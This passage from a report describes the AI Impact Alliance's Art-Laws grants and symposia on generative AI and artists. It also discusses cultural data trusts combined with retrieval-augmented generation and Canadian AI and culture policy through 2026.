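The Resource Cluster was meant to turn these concerns into research and training. The AI Impact Alliance announced it on 8 May 2024 with endorsements from Yoshua Bengio and CARFAC Ontario, an association of visual artists (*Art, AI, Law & Society Resource Cluster*, 2024). The Alliance's plans included workshops, three fellowships, an annual conference and standards for using generative AI. It also promised a final report on RAG, consent and business models such as data trusts.

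The Canada Council funded Art-Laws, the cluster's grants and symposium programme, for one year, and Alliance members also contributed. Three artists received $5,000 each to explore the legal and economic effects of generative AI. AI Impact Alliance's call for applications, *The Art-Laws*, specified an intersectional feminist perspective, which considers how sex combines with race, class and other sources of disadvantage.

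The grantees worked on different subjects, as AI Impact Alliance's *Art-Laws 2025 Exhibit & Insights* (2025) describes. Quelemia Sparrow, a Musqueam actor, director and playwright, worked on data sovereignty, cultural intellectual property and AI in Indigenous storytelling. Natacha Clitandre, a visual artist, explored how AI reshapes physical and digital spaces. Eija Loponen-Stephenson, an artist and performance researcher, examined the authenticity and economic value of abstract expressionist painting now that a generator can imitate its look without the artist's gesture, which buyers have often prized.

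The jury consisted of Aurélie Petit, Karen Vanderborght and Goddard, and its evaluation grid used eight best practices. These are almost certainly the petition's eight guidelines, which Goddard also calls best practices for curating art about AI ethics. Several make sensible criteria, especially the one about who leads a project and who benefits. The second guideline is a problem for a research grant, because an artist who expects generative AI to destroy her profession would have to avoid saying so in a frightening way. The Alliance did not always follow this guideline itself, and advertised the final symposium as a way to help prevent "an AI-assisted Tech Coup".

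The symposia were held online. According to AI Impact Alliance's *Events*, the first was planned for 26 and 27 November 2024, with an evening to meet the grantees and a day of panels on gender, chatbots, music and intellectual property. Sébastien Gambs, a computer scientist in Montreal, was to discuss how well generative models handle bias, and the Australian lawyer Patricia Adjei was to speak on Indigenous cultural rights. The music panel set aside 40 minutes for drafting recommendations. The second symposium, on 23 January 2025, covered AI's energy use and what it might mean for reviving Indigenous languages.

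The grantees were to present their work at the third, on 27 March 2025. The programme also included a survey of Quebec artists' use of AI and a discussion of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and technology. The programme was meant to inform public policy and attendance was free, but the Alliance reserved the recordings for its members.

The theme of the last symposium was "creativism", the Alliance's word for deliberately using art as a form of activism, legal research and economic criticism to influence how governments regulate AI and support culture. Its methods include interactive storytelling, imagining future designs, and building AI prototypes with the public. Creativism treats making art as a way to investigate the problem, whereas artists in the 2019 workshops made recommendations after a day of discussion.

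An earlier work, "Peace & Doves", is a good example. Goddard asked a generator for a dove in the style of Picasso, put the image on a sample T-shirt, and asked whether copying a rich, dead artist is less of a theft. The T-shirt makes an abstract legal problem easy to grasp. Copyright protects Picasso's particular paintings, in Canada until the end of 2043, but generally not his style, though a visitor would have to learn that distinction from a lawyer or Goddard's notes. Her drawings of the girl are more useful as evidence, because they show a harmful result that other people can try to reproduce. Someone would have to repeat the prompts many times to find out how often it happens.

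### Cultural data trusts

The Alliance planned to study business models that combined RAG with artists' data trusts, which would apply the idea behind marine data trusts to creative work. Artists' data trusts resemble the data co-ops that Goddard's conference proposed in 2018, but trustees, rather than voting members, make the day-to-day decisions and must act in the artists' interest. The March 2025 programme cited a British arts-led trust as inspiration, and its speakers included Jennifer Ding, data steward for a collection of choral recordings made for a Serpentine exhibition in London.

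In an artists' trust, each artist might choose which works to include and which uses to allow, perhaps permitting university research but refusing commercial image generators. The trustees would negotiate a licence with a developer, check that the developer keeps to the terms, and distribute the money after paying their costs. A trust representing thousands of artists might be able to negotiate with a large AI company, which a single illustrator has little hope of doing.

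The payments could be small. If 2,000 artists license their work for $500,000 and a fifth goes to administration, an equal split gives each artist $200. If the trustees pay per work, a photographer with 5,000 pictures gets 100 times as much as a sculptor with 50. Paying by influence on the output sounds fairer, but it requires estimating how much one painting contributed to a generated image, which is difficult and easy to dispute.

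Retrieval makes this easier, which is the best reason for combining the two ideas. A RAG system can record each work it retrieves, so an artist whose essays account for 300 of 10,000 retrievals could receive 3% of the fees, though the people whose work trained the underlying model would still get nothing. The artist could also withdraw her essays at any time. Withdrawing a work from a trained model is much harder, because deleting the file doesn't change the model and the developer may have to retrain it. A licence can require this, but the developer will want a discount in return.

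A storyteller may own the recording of a traditional story but have no authority to let a company use the story itself. Sparrow's subject, cultural intellectual property, raises this problem. The trustees would need the community's consent as well as the storyteller's, and would have to know who can give it on the community's behalf.

The hardest problem is getting developers to pay at all. A company that has already copied the works, or believes the law allows it to, has little reason to buy a licence. In its speech on Canada's AI bill, the coalition CDEC (2024) argued that the Copyright Act already prohibits unauthorised use, but that creators cannot enforce it properly because developers conceal their training data. If that is right, a disclosure rule would strengthen a trust's bargaining position more than a better trust deed would.

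### The last activity and Canadian policy in 2026

The Alliance's last dated activity on record is the symposium of 27 March 2025. The Alliance had said that observations, questions and "possibly some recommendations" would follow. An undated description of Art-Laws on the grants site FundMyArt repeats the Alliance's statement that the first edition was over and that it was still drafting these observations. Neither the observations nor the promised report on RAG and data trusts appears to be public. The Alliance may have continued its work with less publicity, but a second round of grants would normally have required a public call.

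Canadian policy has since moved closer to some of its goals. The federal government announced an AI and Culture Advisory Council in March 2026. Cultural Policy Hub (2026) welcomed the council but noted that its influence "remains to be seen". The government's national AI strategy also includes a $50 million Creative Technology Program to help the cultural sector adapt, which is only about $70 for each person employed in Canada's creative sector.

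To design the programme, the heritage department surveyed artists and cultural organisations until 15 September 2026 on how they had adopted AI, what difficulties they had met and what worried them. Respondents could raise objections, but the survey's stated subject was the sector's readiness to adopt AI, whereas Goddard had campaigned over the terms on which AI companies may use artists' work.

On that question, the House of Commons heritage committee has recommended authorisation, remuneration and transparency, including disclosure of the sources of training data. These recommendations don't bind the government. A witness told a House of Commons committee that the government had gone from proposing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to warning against too much emphasis on regulation. At a public roundtable that the Cultural Policy Hub co-hosted in July 2026, panellists were still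 asking for clearer copyright rules, consent and payment. They also criticised one-off surveys and selective meetings, and suggested workshops where artists and civil society could help design policy from the start.
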